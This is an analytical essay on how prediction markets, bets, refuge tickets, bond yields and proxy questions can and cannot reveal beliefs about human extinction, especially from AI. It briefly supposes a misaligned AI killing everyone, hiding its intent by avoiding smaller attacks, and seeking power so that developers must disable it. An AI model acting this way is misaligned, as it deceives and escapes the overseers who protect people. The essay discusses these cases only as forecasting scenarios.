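Scrooge McDuck, in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, says that these markets "trade more like opinion polls", partly because even holders of "no" can earn more elsewhere. A comment on *AI doom markets* similarly calls them "mana-weighted polls". At a price of 14%, a "no" share costs 86 mana and pays 100 at the end of 2099, a return of about 0.2% a year. A trader who could earn 5% a year on other markets would pay less than 3 mana for that share, even if she were certain that humanity would survive. Traders therefore gain so little by correcting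 the price that it can stay wherever the most enthusiastic of them have left it. Some people may also buy "yes" hoping to resell it after alarming news, which makes the price partly a forecast of other traders' opinions.

The creator of another Manifold market, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky was to settle in 2030, warned that it probably wouldn't resolve if everyone died, but argued that this distorted the price less than one might think. Most people didn't expect the world to end before 2030 and would bet as usual. Manifold was also offering interest-free loans on bets, so anyone who did could bet freely, expecting never to repay.

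The first point is reasonable for a market on some other event, but it doesn't help a market on extinction itself.

The loans could make a market on extinction worse. Suppose Manifold lends traders their full stake. A trader who buys "yes" for 14 mana owes 14 if humanity survives and gains nothing if it doesn't. A trader who buys "no" for 86 gains 14 if humanity survives and owes nothing if it doesn't. The main reason not to buy "no" was the long wait, and the loan removes it, which should push the price of "yes" towards zero.

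### What the questions show

| Event | Platform | Forecast | Participants | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans go extinct before 2100 | Metaculus | 1% | about 1,700 | November 2025 |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100 | Metaculus | 2% | 76 | October 2025 |
| Humans are extinct five years after AGI | Metaculus | 2% | 142 | October 2025 |
| Population falls by at least 10% within five years, by 2100 | Metaculus | 35% | 413 | November 2025 |
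| AI wipes out humanity before 2100 | Manifold | 14% | 814 | June 2026 |

Metaculus shows its 1% forecast of extinction without a caveat. Manifold's estimate may be higher because the site attracts more pessimists, or because the two sites work differently. A Metaculus user who wants points can enter a very low number without staking anything, whereas a Manifold user who wants to lower the price has to tie up mana for decades.

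A low median can also hide a lot of disagreement. For the question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), Metaculus reported a median forecast of 1.0% and a mean of 19.1% in January 2025, when there were 44 forecasters. If both figures count every forecaster equally, the more pessimistic half must have averaged at least 37%. The optimists may have believed their low forecasts, or may have made them to earn more points.

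The forecasts are not always consistent. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* compares an earlier Metaculus forecast of 0.3% for extinction before 2100 with the site's forecasts for a population loss of more than 95%. The ordinary community forecast implied a 12.16% chance of such a loss, and a forecast that gives more weight to people with good records implied 3.66%. Such a loss need not lead to extinction. In November 2025, Metaculus users gave a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million, about 5% of today's. Combining that figure with the earlier forecasts gives a 2.7% or 0.8% chance of extinction, both well above 0.3%. The difference could come from point-chasing on the extinction question, or from different people having answered each question.

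### Exchanges that use real money

Neither Polymarket nor Kalshi appears to list a contract on human extinction. Polymarket briefly offered one on a nuclear detonation in 2026. According to *Everything is gambling now*, it attracted close to a million dollars of trading within hours, and Polymarket then took it down, although the exchange had allowed similar bets in earlier years.

The US statute on event contracts, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*, doesn't mention extinction. It lets the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) block contracts involving illegal activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or similar activities if the agency finds them contrary to the public interest. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the agency approved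 a rule setting out a 90-day review for such contracts, and that it expects to reject the overwhelming majority of those that settle directly on war, terrorism or assassination.

The CFTC would therefore probably reject a contract on extinction through nuclear war. A contract on extinction by an asteroid seems to fall outside the listed activities, and one covering every cause is harder to classify. In a review, the CFTC would consider whether traders could use the contract to hedge, whether its price would be informative and whether the exchange could settle it reliably. A contract on extinction does badly on all three, because nobody would be left to settle it or collect the winnings.

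### Two explanations for a low number

If traders care only about money they can collect, a contract that pays out on extinction would trade near zero whether the world is safe or very dangerous.

Forecasts on Metaculus are a little more informative, because people there have other motives. The site's earlier forecast of 0.3% shows that users can go below 1%. Anyone who cared only about points would have done so, but about half of the forecasters reported roughly 1% or more, which suggests that many also cared about something else. They may still have reported less than they believed. In the model above, a report of 1% could come from someone who believes 1% and ignores the points, someone who believes 10% and cares ten times as much about the points as about honesty, or someone who believes 50% and cares a hundred times as much.

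Changes in a forecast can be easier to interpret than its level. In the model, the best report of a small probability is roughly proportional to the belief, so if the forecasters and their motives stay the same, a doubled forecast suggests that their belief has doubled. But the rise from 0.3% to 1% on Metaculus may partly reflect new forecasters joining.

One objection to ignoring these numbers altogether is that anyone who still needs an estimate must get it somewhere else. The commenter who quoted the half-joking advice also raised this objection. Metaculus publishes its numbers, so its errors are easy to see, while other sources may have larger errors that nobody notices. The commenter took the objection seriously but still thought readers should rely less on Metaculus for these questions and more on other sources.

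## Paying before the event: advance bets, refuge tickets and interest rates

A forecaster who expects extinction has more reason to bet if she is paid beforehand, while she can still spend the money. Two people can arrange this privately. Hanson has proposed a public version, a market in places in disaster shelters, and anyone can already make a similar trade in the bond market by borrowing or saving.

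### Bets in which the optimist pays first

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100. If AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. Yudkowsky can spend the $100 even if AI does end the world by then, and Caplan makes a profit if it doesn't.

Under the terms, the world has ended only if no biological humans remain on the Earth's surface, so Yudkowsky could win even if people survived in mine shafts. If somebody deliberately used an AI under their control to end the world, Caplan would win but could not collect. Caplan would have accepted the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he couldn't collect whatever the cause was. The clause about AI therefore makes little difference to the money.

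Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports PauseAI, made a larger bet in 2024. At his request, a donor to animal charities gave 10,000 euros to the group, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay 20,000 euros, adjusted for inflation, to the donor or an organisation he chooses. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a similar bet with Colbourn, whose name he spells Colburn. Caplan paid $250 and is to receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030.

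It is possible to work out how pessimistic someone must be for such a bet to pay. Let A be the amount she receives now and B the amount she repays after T years if humanity survives, both in today's prices. Let r be the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, at which she would exchange money now for money later if she were sure of surviving. If she puts the probability of extinction at p, her expected repayment is worth (1 − p)B/(1 + r)^T today. She gains if this is less than A, which means that p must be above

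1 − (A/B)(1 + r)^T.

| Real interest rate | Caplan and Yudkowsky, 13 years | Colbourn's 10,000 euros, 3.67 years | Caplan and Colbourn, taken as 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% | 39% |
| 10% | below zero | 29% | 27% |
| 15% | below zero | 16% | 13% |

In all three bets, the pessimist receives half of what she may have to repay. If the interest rate is zero, and only then, taking the bet amounts to claiming that the chance of extinction is at least 50%. Where the table has "below zero", she should take the bet even if she is certain that humanity will survive, because it is a cheap loan.

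### Why the bet may only reveal borrowing costs

Money that doubles in 13 years grows by about 5.5% a year. Caplan describes his bet with Yudkowsky as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below that level, because at 5.5% he could double his money without betting. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, since the end of the world would cancel his mortgage too.

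Sumner's question exposes a weakness in the formula. Suppose the pessimist can borrow from a bank at 4% after inflation. Extinction would cancel that debt as well as the bet, so she should choose whichever is cheaper, whatever she believes about extinction. Likewise, if the optimist keeps his $100 and buys bonds, extinction would destroy their value, so he should compare the return on the bet with the return on the bonds. The donor in the 10,000 euro bet reasoned this way. He expected a real return of 5% a year on shares, which would turn 10,000 euros into about 12,000. He therefore needed to receive only 60% of the promised 20,000 euros, and he expected to receive 90%. He didn't use his estimate of the extinction risk, one in ten million a year, in this calculation.

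The break-even probability is therefore informative only about a pessimist who can't borrow more cheaply elsewhere and who spends the money before the end. Colbourn met the second condition, since the money went straight to PauseAI, but he only partly met the first. He had assets but an irregular income, so banks had refused him a mortgage. He could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at about 10%, while the bet costs him about 21% a year if humanity survives. One commenter said he would do better to borrow 10,000 and repay about 15,000 four years later.

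He also accepted because he wanted to show publicly how worried he was, and because he thought that 10,000 dollars given to PauseAI in 2024 would do much more good than 19,000 given at the end of 2027. He hoped to more than double his capital by then if humanity survived. With that rate of return in the formula, the break-even probability is below zero. Colbourn said he saw about a 50% chance of never having to repay, but readers could not have inferred this from the bet alone.

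Yudkowsky's bet is even harder to interpret, because he said it did not necessarily reflect a strong belief. He explained that he was jokingly trying to use Caplan's winning streak to save the world. Caplan had won all his bets, whereas Yudkowsky had lost thousands of dollars on each of two bets he made in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo beating Lee Sedol and the other against Donald Trump becoming president.

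### Default, and the challenge to borrow

The optimist also risks not being repaid even if humanity survives. One commenter on the 2017 bet thought the most important uncertainty was whether the two men, or their estates, would remember the bet and bother to settle it. If Caplan saw a 20% chance of not being paid even though humanity survived, his expected return would fall from 5.5% to 3.7% a year. Another commenter suspected that Yudkowsky's reliability as a debtor was connected to his views on AI. Someone who really expects the world to end soon has little reason to save for a repayment she doesn't expect to make.

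Collateral would protect the optimist, but it can remove the pessimist's reason to bet. If Colbourn had to lock up 20,000 euros to guarantee a payment of 10,000, he could do more for PauseAI by giving it his own money. A house might work better as collateral because he could keep using it, but he had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce such a contract. He preferred to rely on his public reputation, which he said was worth more to him than the stake.

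Caplan argues that people who took their pessimism about AI seriously would be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claimed to be. However, how much someone should borrow depends on how pessimistic she is. Suppose she will earn the same amount before and after the critical date, can borrow without interest, and has logarithmic utility. If she gives extinction a 20% chance, she should borrow only 11% of one period's income. At 50% she should borrow a third, and at 90% about four-fifths. If the total interest on the loan is 25%, she shouldn't borrow at all at a 20% chance of extinction.

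There are other reasons not to borrow. Banks limit loans according to income, and a researcher who already has enough to live on may have no good use for more money. Someone working to prevent the disaster also has reason to plan for the futures in which she succeeds and has to repay her debts. Caplan's challenge is reasonable for people who are nearly certain of extinction by 2030, but a lack of borrowing is weak evidence that someone doesn't really believe the chance is 20%.

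### A proper score paid in advance

A single bet shows at most whether a belief is above or below the break-even point. An organiser could learn more by letting the forecaster choose from a range of bets. Suppose she reports a probability r for extinction, receives 2r − r² now, and repays 2r if humanity survives. If she believes p and there is no interest, she expects

2r − r² − (1 − p)2r = p² − (r − p)².

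Her expected profit is highest when r equals p, so she does best by reporting what she believes, even though nobody could score her after extinction. The payments give her the same incentives as the Brier rule, but come at times when she can use them. With amounts in thousands of dollars, a forecaster who believes 10% and reports it gets $190 now and owes $200 if humanity survives, for an expected profit of $10. If she reports 20%, she gets $360 now and owes $400 if humanity survives, and expects to break even.

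Unlike weighting, advance payment works even if nobody can be scored after the event, but the organiser must know very precisely how the forecaster values the later payment. The organiser can add interest to the 2r repayment, but must use the forecaster's own interest rate. Let k be the true cost to the forecaster, in today's money, of a repayment that the organiser values at $1, if humanity survives. Her best report is then 1 − (1 − p)k, or 0% if that is negative.

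| Belief | Best report if k = 0.95 | If k = 0.98 | If k = 1 | If k = 1.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| 20% | 24% | 22% | 20% | 18% |
| 50% | 53% | 51% | 50% | 49% |

Over ten years, an error of 0.2 percentage points in the annual interest rate changes k by 2%. A forecaster who thinks she has a 5% chance of escaping repayment has a k of 0.95, so she does best by reporting 6% when she believes 1%. The method could therefore work fairly well for people who think the risk is large, but it can't reliably distinguish a belief of 1% from one of 0% or 5%. It also doesn't give forecasters better information about extinction, though it may give them a reason to look for some.

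Another way to avoid settling up after extinction is to bet on a dangerous event that humanity survives. A commenter on Caplan's 2017 post said that he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and would receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody created a superintelligent AI not aligned with human values and the world survived. Ignoring interest, the commenter would break even on average if the chance of both was 1%. The odds don't show whether Yudkowsky thought such an AI was unlikely or thought that nobody would survive it.

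### Refuge tickets

Hanson's proposal replaces the cash payout with a refuge ticket, which may be worth more as a disaster approaches. In *Refuge Markets*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he imagines a shelter, perhaps in a mine, with enough food and power for years. Forty expert hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers live there, along with ten people who maintain the equipment and thirty amateurs. The shelter stays locked to keep out pandemics and opens every six months for supplies and new residents. A ticket entitles its holder to one of the amateur places for a stated period. Organisers would auction tickets years ahead, and buyers could then trade them. A trader who thinks the risk is higher than the price implies can buy a ticket and resell it when others become worried, before any disaster happens.

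The price of a place in a shelter also depends on things unrelated to disasters, such as interest rates and how rich people are. Hanson therefore proposes pairing each refuge with a resort that offers a similarly basic life but little protection. The number of resort tickets it takes to buy one refuge ticket then indicates the risk of disaster. His later post, *Compare Refuge, Resort*, suggests a cheap hotel near an airport with a refuge dug underneath it. He estimates that sheltering 36 people for four years would cost $2 million, or less than $14,000 per person per year.

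Suppose a month at the resort is worth $1,000 to a buyer, and that a place in the refuge during a disaster would be worth $1 million to her. She thinks there is a 0.1% chance of a disaster that month, and a 25% chance that the ticket would save her if one happened. The refuge ticket is then worth

$1,000 + 0.001 × 0.25 × $1,000,000 = $1,250,

or 1.25 resort tickets. If interest rates or general prosperity change both values in the same proportion, the ratio stays the same. But the ratio alone can't tell us the chance of a disaster. It would also be 1.25 if she saw a 0.5% chance of disaster and a 5% chance that the ticket would save her.

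Hanson was more interested in comparisons between policies. If a government were considering a geo-engineering programme, people could trade tickets valid only if the programme went ahead, and others valid only if it didn't. Suppose a refuge ticket costs 1.10 resort tickets with the programme and 1.25 without it. The extra 0.10 is 60% less than the extra 0.25, which suggests that the programme would reduce the chance of disaster by 60%. Nobody needs to know how much a place in the refuge is worth, or how likely the ticket is to work, as long as both are the same with and without the programme. The calculation also assumes that governments wouldn't tend to adopt the programme for reasons that are themselves signs of danger or safety.

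Several commenters thought tickets would be useless in a real emergency. One predicted that the people in power would confiscate the tickets if the United States and Russia were about to break off diplomatic relations. Another, commenting on Overcoming Bias, doubted that guards would turn away their own families to honour a stranger's ticket. Hanson replied that prices would be useful as long as tickets had a substantial chance of being honoured. The chance of a refuge turning ticket holders away would distort the advice on a policy only if that chance depended on the policy, and he asked which policies could affect it.

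A law that gave the government emergency powers to take over shelters might halve the chance that a ticket would work, without changing the chance of a disaster. In the example, the ratio would fall from 1.25 to 1.125, and the law would appear to have halved the risk. The commenter's point about a diplomatic crisis is also serious, because Hanson had used that event as an example of a condition that people might write into a ticket. His reply works better for policies such as geo-engineering, which have no obvious connection with confiscation.

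Another objection concerned *incomplete markets*, in which people can't trade a separate claim on every possible outcome. Hanson had compared a ticket to an option, a right that its holder may use later, and argued that option prices contain information about whatever the option is on. A commenter replied that this option was on "the world ending plus a lot of other stuff", and that any estimate of the risk would be biased without prices for the other things. The resort ticket corrects for some of these other things, but not for changes in how much people would pay to survive or in how many shelter places are available. Hanson admitted that he didn't know how best to correct for local supply.

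The larger limitation is that a ticket has extra value only in a disaster that the refuge protects against, such as, perhaps, an engineered pandemic. If an AI system could find and kill people in shelters, a refuge ticket would be worth no more than a resort ticket, however likely that outcome was. Hanson suggested building refuges with several levels of protection and comparing their ticket prices, which would show how severe traders expected disasters to be. But even the ticket price for the strongest refuge wouldn't directly measure the risk of disasters that the refuge couldn't withstand.

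Somebody would also have to build the refuges, and Hanson accepted that ticket sales wouldn't cover the cost. He thought a subsidy was justified because the market would provide information and the refuges would make it more likely that some people survived. He also thought that tickets for real services would probably avoid gambling laws, which might spare them some of the trouble that event contracts face.

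### A bond as a bet on survival

Lending money until after the date when the world might end is a bet that it won't, as one commenter on Hanson's proposal pointed out when another complained that nobody would take such a bet. But as a reply noted, dozens of other things also affect interest rates.

Consider a contract that pays $1 in ten years if humanity survives and nothing otherwise. Compare it with a bond that pays $1 in ten years and has no risk of ordinary default. If humanity survives, both pay $1. If it doesn't, the bond's owner can't collect either. The two are the same asset and should have the same price, which, if investors care equally about a dollar at either date apart from a fixed discount for waiting, is

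(1 − p)/(1 + r₀)^T.

Here p is the probability of extinction before the payment, T is the number of years, and r₀ is what the real interest rate would be without that risk. The information about extinction is in how far the survival contract's price falls below $1, and the bond's interest rate contains the same information. Listing a survival contract on an exchange would therefore add nothing to what can be learned from bonds. Comparing its price with the price of an extinction contract, which is always zero, would wrongly suggest that survival is certain.

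If interest rates would be 2% without the risk, a 10% chance of extinction within ten years raises the ten-year rate to 3.1%, and a 20% chance raises it to 4.3%. The effect is largest for loans that end soon after the danger. If investors saw a 50% chance of extinction within five years, the five-year rate would be about 15 percentage points higher. If they thought the danger would then be over, the thirty-year rate would rise by only 2.4 points.

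Hanson overlooked this channel in *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe*, another Overcoming Bias post, which says that markets wouldn't price in extinction because it destroys all assets and investors. The post discusses a study by the economists Pindyck and Wang, who used financial data to infer how likely investors think large economic shocks are. They found a 57% chance that a sudden shock would destroy at least 15% of capital within fifty years. Hanson extended their formula and got only a 1.6 in 100,000 chance that a shock would destroy more than half of capital within two centuries. With a more pessimistic estimate from other researchers, the chance of losing half rose to 85%, but the chance of losing 95% was still one in a million. He took this as a sign that extinction was unlikely too, but conceded that very large disasters may not follow the same pattern as smaller ones. A misaligned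 AI could also kill everyone without destroying 95% of capital.

### Why growth confuses the signal

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, proposed watching real interest rates for signs that investors expect transformative AI. They consider two extremes: AI raises world economic growth above 30% a year, or it kills everyone. People who expect to be much richer or to be killed have less reason to save, so lenders would demand higher interest in both cases.

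Their starting point is a standard equation called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ.

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. ρ measures how much people prefer to consume sooner, and it includes the annual risk of extinction. σ measures how willing people are to let their consumption vary over time. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. An extinction risk of 29% a year would raise the rate by roughly as much as the extra growth, so we can't tell from a high rate whether investors expect extinction or rapid growth. Share prices might help a little, because expecting extinction would lower them, but expecting faster growth could raise or lower them.

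Low rates looked more informative. In the original forum post, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong.

The argument that growth raises interest rates has exceptions. If people care only about how much they consume compared with everyone else, growth that benefits everybody gives them no reason to save less. The same is true if a stream of new goods keeps extra money as valuable as ever. According to Chow and colleagues, extinction risk would still raise interest rates in both cases, so the theoretical case for a link with interest rates is in some ways stronger for extinction than for growth. People also save more when they fear that AI might make them poorer, which lowers interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*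 (2025) raised a related doubt, that "economic growth" isn't a single thing.

But the evidence is mostly about growth. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries, and found that countries' real interest rates tend to be higher when forecasters expect faster growth. Economists can't run a similar test for human extinction. The latest version of the paper, from June 2026, keeps the main argument. According to the summary of that argument in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), extinction risk and expected growth affect interest rates in the same way, while greater uncertainty can push them down.

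One well-informed investor also cannot easily correct the rate. If she sees that extinction is likely, she can stop saving and spend more, but millions of people would have to do the same before interest rates moved much. She could instead bet that long-term bonds will fall in price. That bet pays off before the disaster only if other investors come to share her view, so it is partly a bet on their opinions.

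In a March 2026 interview for Beckworth's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin said that the 30-year real interest rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the historical range. He thought this ruled out any strong expectation of growth above 10% or so in the near future, but not of 5% growth. He also said that AI companies were probably already raising interest rates by borrowing so much to build data centres. This borrowing would raise rates whether or not the companies' investors were worried about extinction.

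We can infer much less from a rate of 2.75% about a moderate risk of extinction spread over 30 years. With σ at 1 and ordinary growth of 1% a year, growth accounts for one point of the rate, leaving 1.75. If people had no other reason to prefer consuming sooner, all 1.75 points could be extinction risk, or about 41% over 30 years. If ordinary impatience accounts for one point, the remaining 0.75 implies a risk of 20%. If σ is 0.5, growth accounts for two points, and one point of impatience more than covers the remaining 0.75, leaving nothing for extinction. Economists don't know these quantities precisely enough to choose between the three answers. Shorter-term rates are better evidence against a large and imminent risk, because if investors believed in even a 50% chance of extinction within five years and acted on it, the effect on rates would be impossible to miss.

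### Bond yields when new models come out

Changes in interest rates over a few days or weeks avoid some of this difficulty, because impatience and ordinary growth prospects should hardly change in that time. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi examine 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They track the yields (annual returns from buying at current prices) on ordinary US government bonds and on TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices.

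Yields fell after the releases, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors took the releases as signs of faster growth or greater danger. To test whether this was chance, the researchers repeated the analysis 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates from the same years. For a window of 15 trading days either side of the release, and after allowing for the number of bonds tested, changes this large in either direction would occur by chance about 4% of the time. With 30 days either side, the figure was 13%.

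Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases after which the date moved earlier, but did not change significantly around the other 13. A simple reading of the Ramsey rule predicts instead that yields rise when news suggests faster progress.

One possibility is that the releases made investors less afraid of extinction. In a simplified model, the average release would have had to lower the annual probability of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases this adds up to 2.93 points, so the probability would have had to start at 2.93% a year or more, which is about 59% over thirty years. Bond investors are unlikely to have thought it was that high in November 2022. Alternatively,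 in the same model, each release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year, which is also surprisingly large.

Comparing an ordinary government bond with a TIPS that pays out on the same date tests whether extinction could be the whole explanation. Both would become worthless after extinction, so a change in that risk leaves the ratio of their prices unchanged. Around the releases, the ratio did change for bonds lasting nine years or more. Something other than the chance of extinction or unlimited abundance must therefore have changed, perhaps expected inflation, though the chance of extinction may also have changed.

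Other economists have suggested reasons why good news about AI could lower yields:

- Caleb Maresca's model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), allows people to differ in what they own. AI may enrich shareholders while making life less secure for the people who buy safe bonds. In his main calculations, growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls almost to zero.
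- Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, argues that AI shifts income towards owners of capital, who save more of it, and that this gradually lowers interest rates.
- Kung, Lustig and Paron, in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that faster growth would make US government debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi find little support for this, because the price of insurance against a US default mostly didn't respond to the releases.

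Any of these effects could hide a growing fear of extinction. If a new model raised the perceived risk by 0.1 points a year and the extra saving lowered yields by 0.2, an observer would see a fall of 0.1 and might conclude that investors felt safer. The type of release may also matter. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of models with private weights but rose around those of models that anyone could download.

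The rise in long-term rates since 2020 doesn't seem to be a response to AI news either. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) studies the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Many US estimates of this rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in four daily estimates, based on bond prices, over the three days around each major AI release. In total, the estimates fell by between 0.23 and 0.35 percentage points. News about government borrowing accounted for about a fifth of the overall rise, and the days around the Federal Reserve's policy meetings accounted for none of it.

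Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle and warn that their sample is short. Investors may also have changed their minds about AI on days when no company released a model, as they read about it or began using it at work. Policymakers disagree about whether AI will raise or lower rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, has raised his estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity, while the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, expects AI to hold down inflation, leaving room for lower rates. Until economists can explain how much of a one-point rise has ordinary causes, they can't say whether any of it reflects fear of extinction. An extinction risk of one percentage point a year would amount to about 26% over thirty years.

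## Scoring nearer events in place of extinction

Interest rates reflect growth, impatience and inflation as well as any fear of extinction. A question about one event is narrower, and if people are likely to survive the event, someone can score the forecasts as usual. Armstrong and others have therefore suggested proxy questions, which resolve sooner or more safely than the question of interest and provide evidence about it.

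Suppose a forecaster is thinking about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and the proxy question is whether an AI system will cause a major disaster by 2030. She gives the disaster a 20% chance. If it happens, she will put the chance of extinction at 10%, and if it doesn't, at 1%. Her probability of extinction today is therefore

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%.

| Her estimate | Value | Can anyone score it? |
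|---|---|---|
| Disaster by 2030 | 20% | Yes, in 2030 |
| Extinction, if the disaster happens | 10% | Only if the disaster happens and humanity survives to 2100 |
| Extinction, if it doesn't | 1% | Only if there is no disaster and humanity survives to 2100 |

In 2030 one of the last two estimates will be void because its condition was not met. The other will be an ordinary forecast of extinction, for which a report of zero scores best. The scoring gives her a reason to be honest only about the 20%. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that the disaster would kill everyone before the question resolved, even there the report that scores best is about 19%.

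A second forecaster might agree about the 20% but put the other two estimates at 1% and 0.1%. His probability of extinction is then 0.28%, a tenth of hers, yet they will get identical scores in 2030.

### Near misses

Armstrong's *Futarchy xrisks and near misses* gives several examples of near misses, including a large meteor that passes between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war involving a nuclear power, and accidents with nuclear material or biotechnology. A market can estimate how often these happen. To convert that frequency into a risk of extinction, we also need to know how many near misses there are for each disaster.

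For meteors, we can roughly estimate the ratio of hits to near passes from geometry. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so a disc that reaches out to the Moon has about 3,600 times the area of the Earth's cross-section. If we ignore gravity, about one in 3,600 of the objects that cross the disc will hit us. We have no such calculation for wars. No conventional war has turned into a nuclear one since 1945, so we can't tell from the record whether the ratio of nuclear wars to conventional ones is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

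The ratio also has to stay roughly constant, so that near misses and disasters rise and fall together. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang tested this for airlines in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000). For each major US jet carrier between 1990 and early 1996, they compared the rate of nonfatal incidents and accidents with a passenger's risk of dying on a randomly chosen flight. The correlation was −0.10 for incidents and −0.34 for serious nonfatal accidents, so airlines with more near misses had, if anything, a lower risk of death. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, the rate of reported incidents and accidents at major US airlines doubled, while passengers' risk of dying fell by two-thirds.

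The comparison between airlines is weaker evidence than it looks, because fatal crashes are so rare that Barnett and Wang couldn't rule out that the seven largest established carriers were all equally safe. If they were, no count of near misses could have predicted which was the most dangerous. The change over time is a bigger problem for Armstrong's proposal, although airlines may simply have reported more of their incidents. People can also learn from a near miss. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline, which presumably made the next crisis less dangerous.

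### Disasters of increasing size

Another approach is to run markets on disasters of several sizes and extrapolate to extinction. The death tolls of wars and epidemics roughly follow a *power law*, in which every tenfold increase in deaths divides the probability by about the same number. Suppose traders see an 8% chance that AI will kill at least a million people by some date, and a 4% chance that it will kill at least 10 million. Each tenfold increase then halves the probability. The world's population of 8 billion is 800 times 10 million, so the same curve gives about a 0.5% chance that AI kills everyone.

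This estimate is very sensitive to the prices. If the second market's price were 3%, the result would be 0.17%, and at 5% it would be 1.3%. Traders may also doubt that an exchange would pay out after a disaster that killed a billion people. Their doubt would lower the prices for the events closest to extinction and make the curve too steep.

Extinction may also not lie on the curve at all. The last survivors are probably the hardest to kill, but a power law in deaths doesn't account for this. In the example, it implies that a disaster that killed 7.6 billion people would have a 98% chance of killing the remaining 400 million too. The Metaculus forecast for such a collapse, mentioned earlier, was only 22%. On the other hand, an AI system planning to kill everyone would have good reason to avoid smaller attacks that might alert people. The markets on smaller disasters could then stay low even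 if extinction was likely.

The organiser must also decide what counts as an AI disaster. If a laboratory uses AI to design a pathogen and an employee accidentally releases it, traders could reasonably disagree about whether AI caused the deaths.

### Conditional trees

Researchers can ask people which events would change their minds, rather than assume a curve. In *Conditional Trees*, a 2024 study for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions. In interviews of about an hour, each person first estimated the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100, then suggested events with at least a 10% chance of happening that would greatly raise the estimate. They usually repeated this for two later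 dates, which produced a branching series of warning signs. The researchers offered $1,000 for the most valuable questions.

The team turned the suggestions into 75 questions with detailed resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the researchers used these answers and other rankings to shorten the list. The same superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven experts worried about AI answered three or six questions each. On average, the superforecasters gave AI-caused extinction a 0.25% chance and the experts gave it 16.8%.

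To compare the questions, McCaslin and colleagues calculated how much a forecaster expects to learn from each answer. Write U for extinction, c for the precursor, and D(x, y) for the expected loss in logarithmic score from reporting y when one believes x:

D(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

The value of information is then

P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + (1 − P(c)) × D(P(U | not c), P(U)).

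A precursor question's value is how much the forecaster expects her score on extinction to improve once she knows whether the precursor happened. The researchers divided this by the improvement she would expect from learning whether extinction happens. For a forecaster who gives the AI disaster a 20% chance, and extinction a 10% chance if the disaster happens and 1% if it doesn't, the result is 14%. She would therefore expect the AI disaster question to settle about a seventh of her uncertainty about extinction. A very unlikely event usually gets a low value, even if it would alarm her greatly.

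| Precursor | Value to superforecasters | Value to experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective, by 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of banking, voting, travel, housing or similar, by 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Developers have to disable an expensive AI that seeks power, by 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Specialists think that small groups will be able to make extinction-level pathogens, by 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
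| AI investment is high but safety work and political attention are inadequate, by 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI is both generally capable and aligned with human values, by 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

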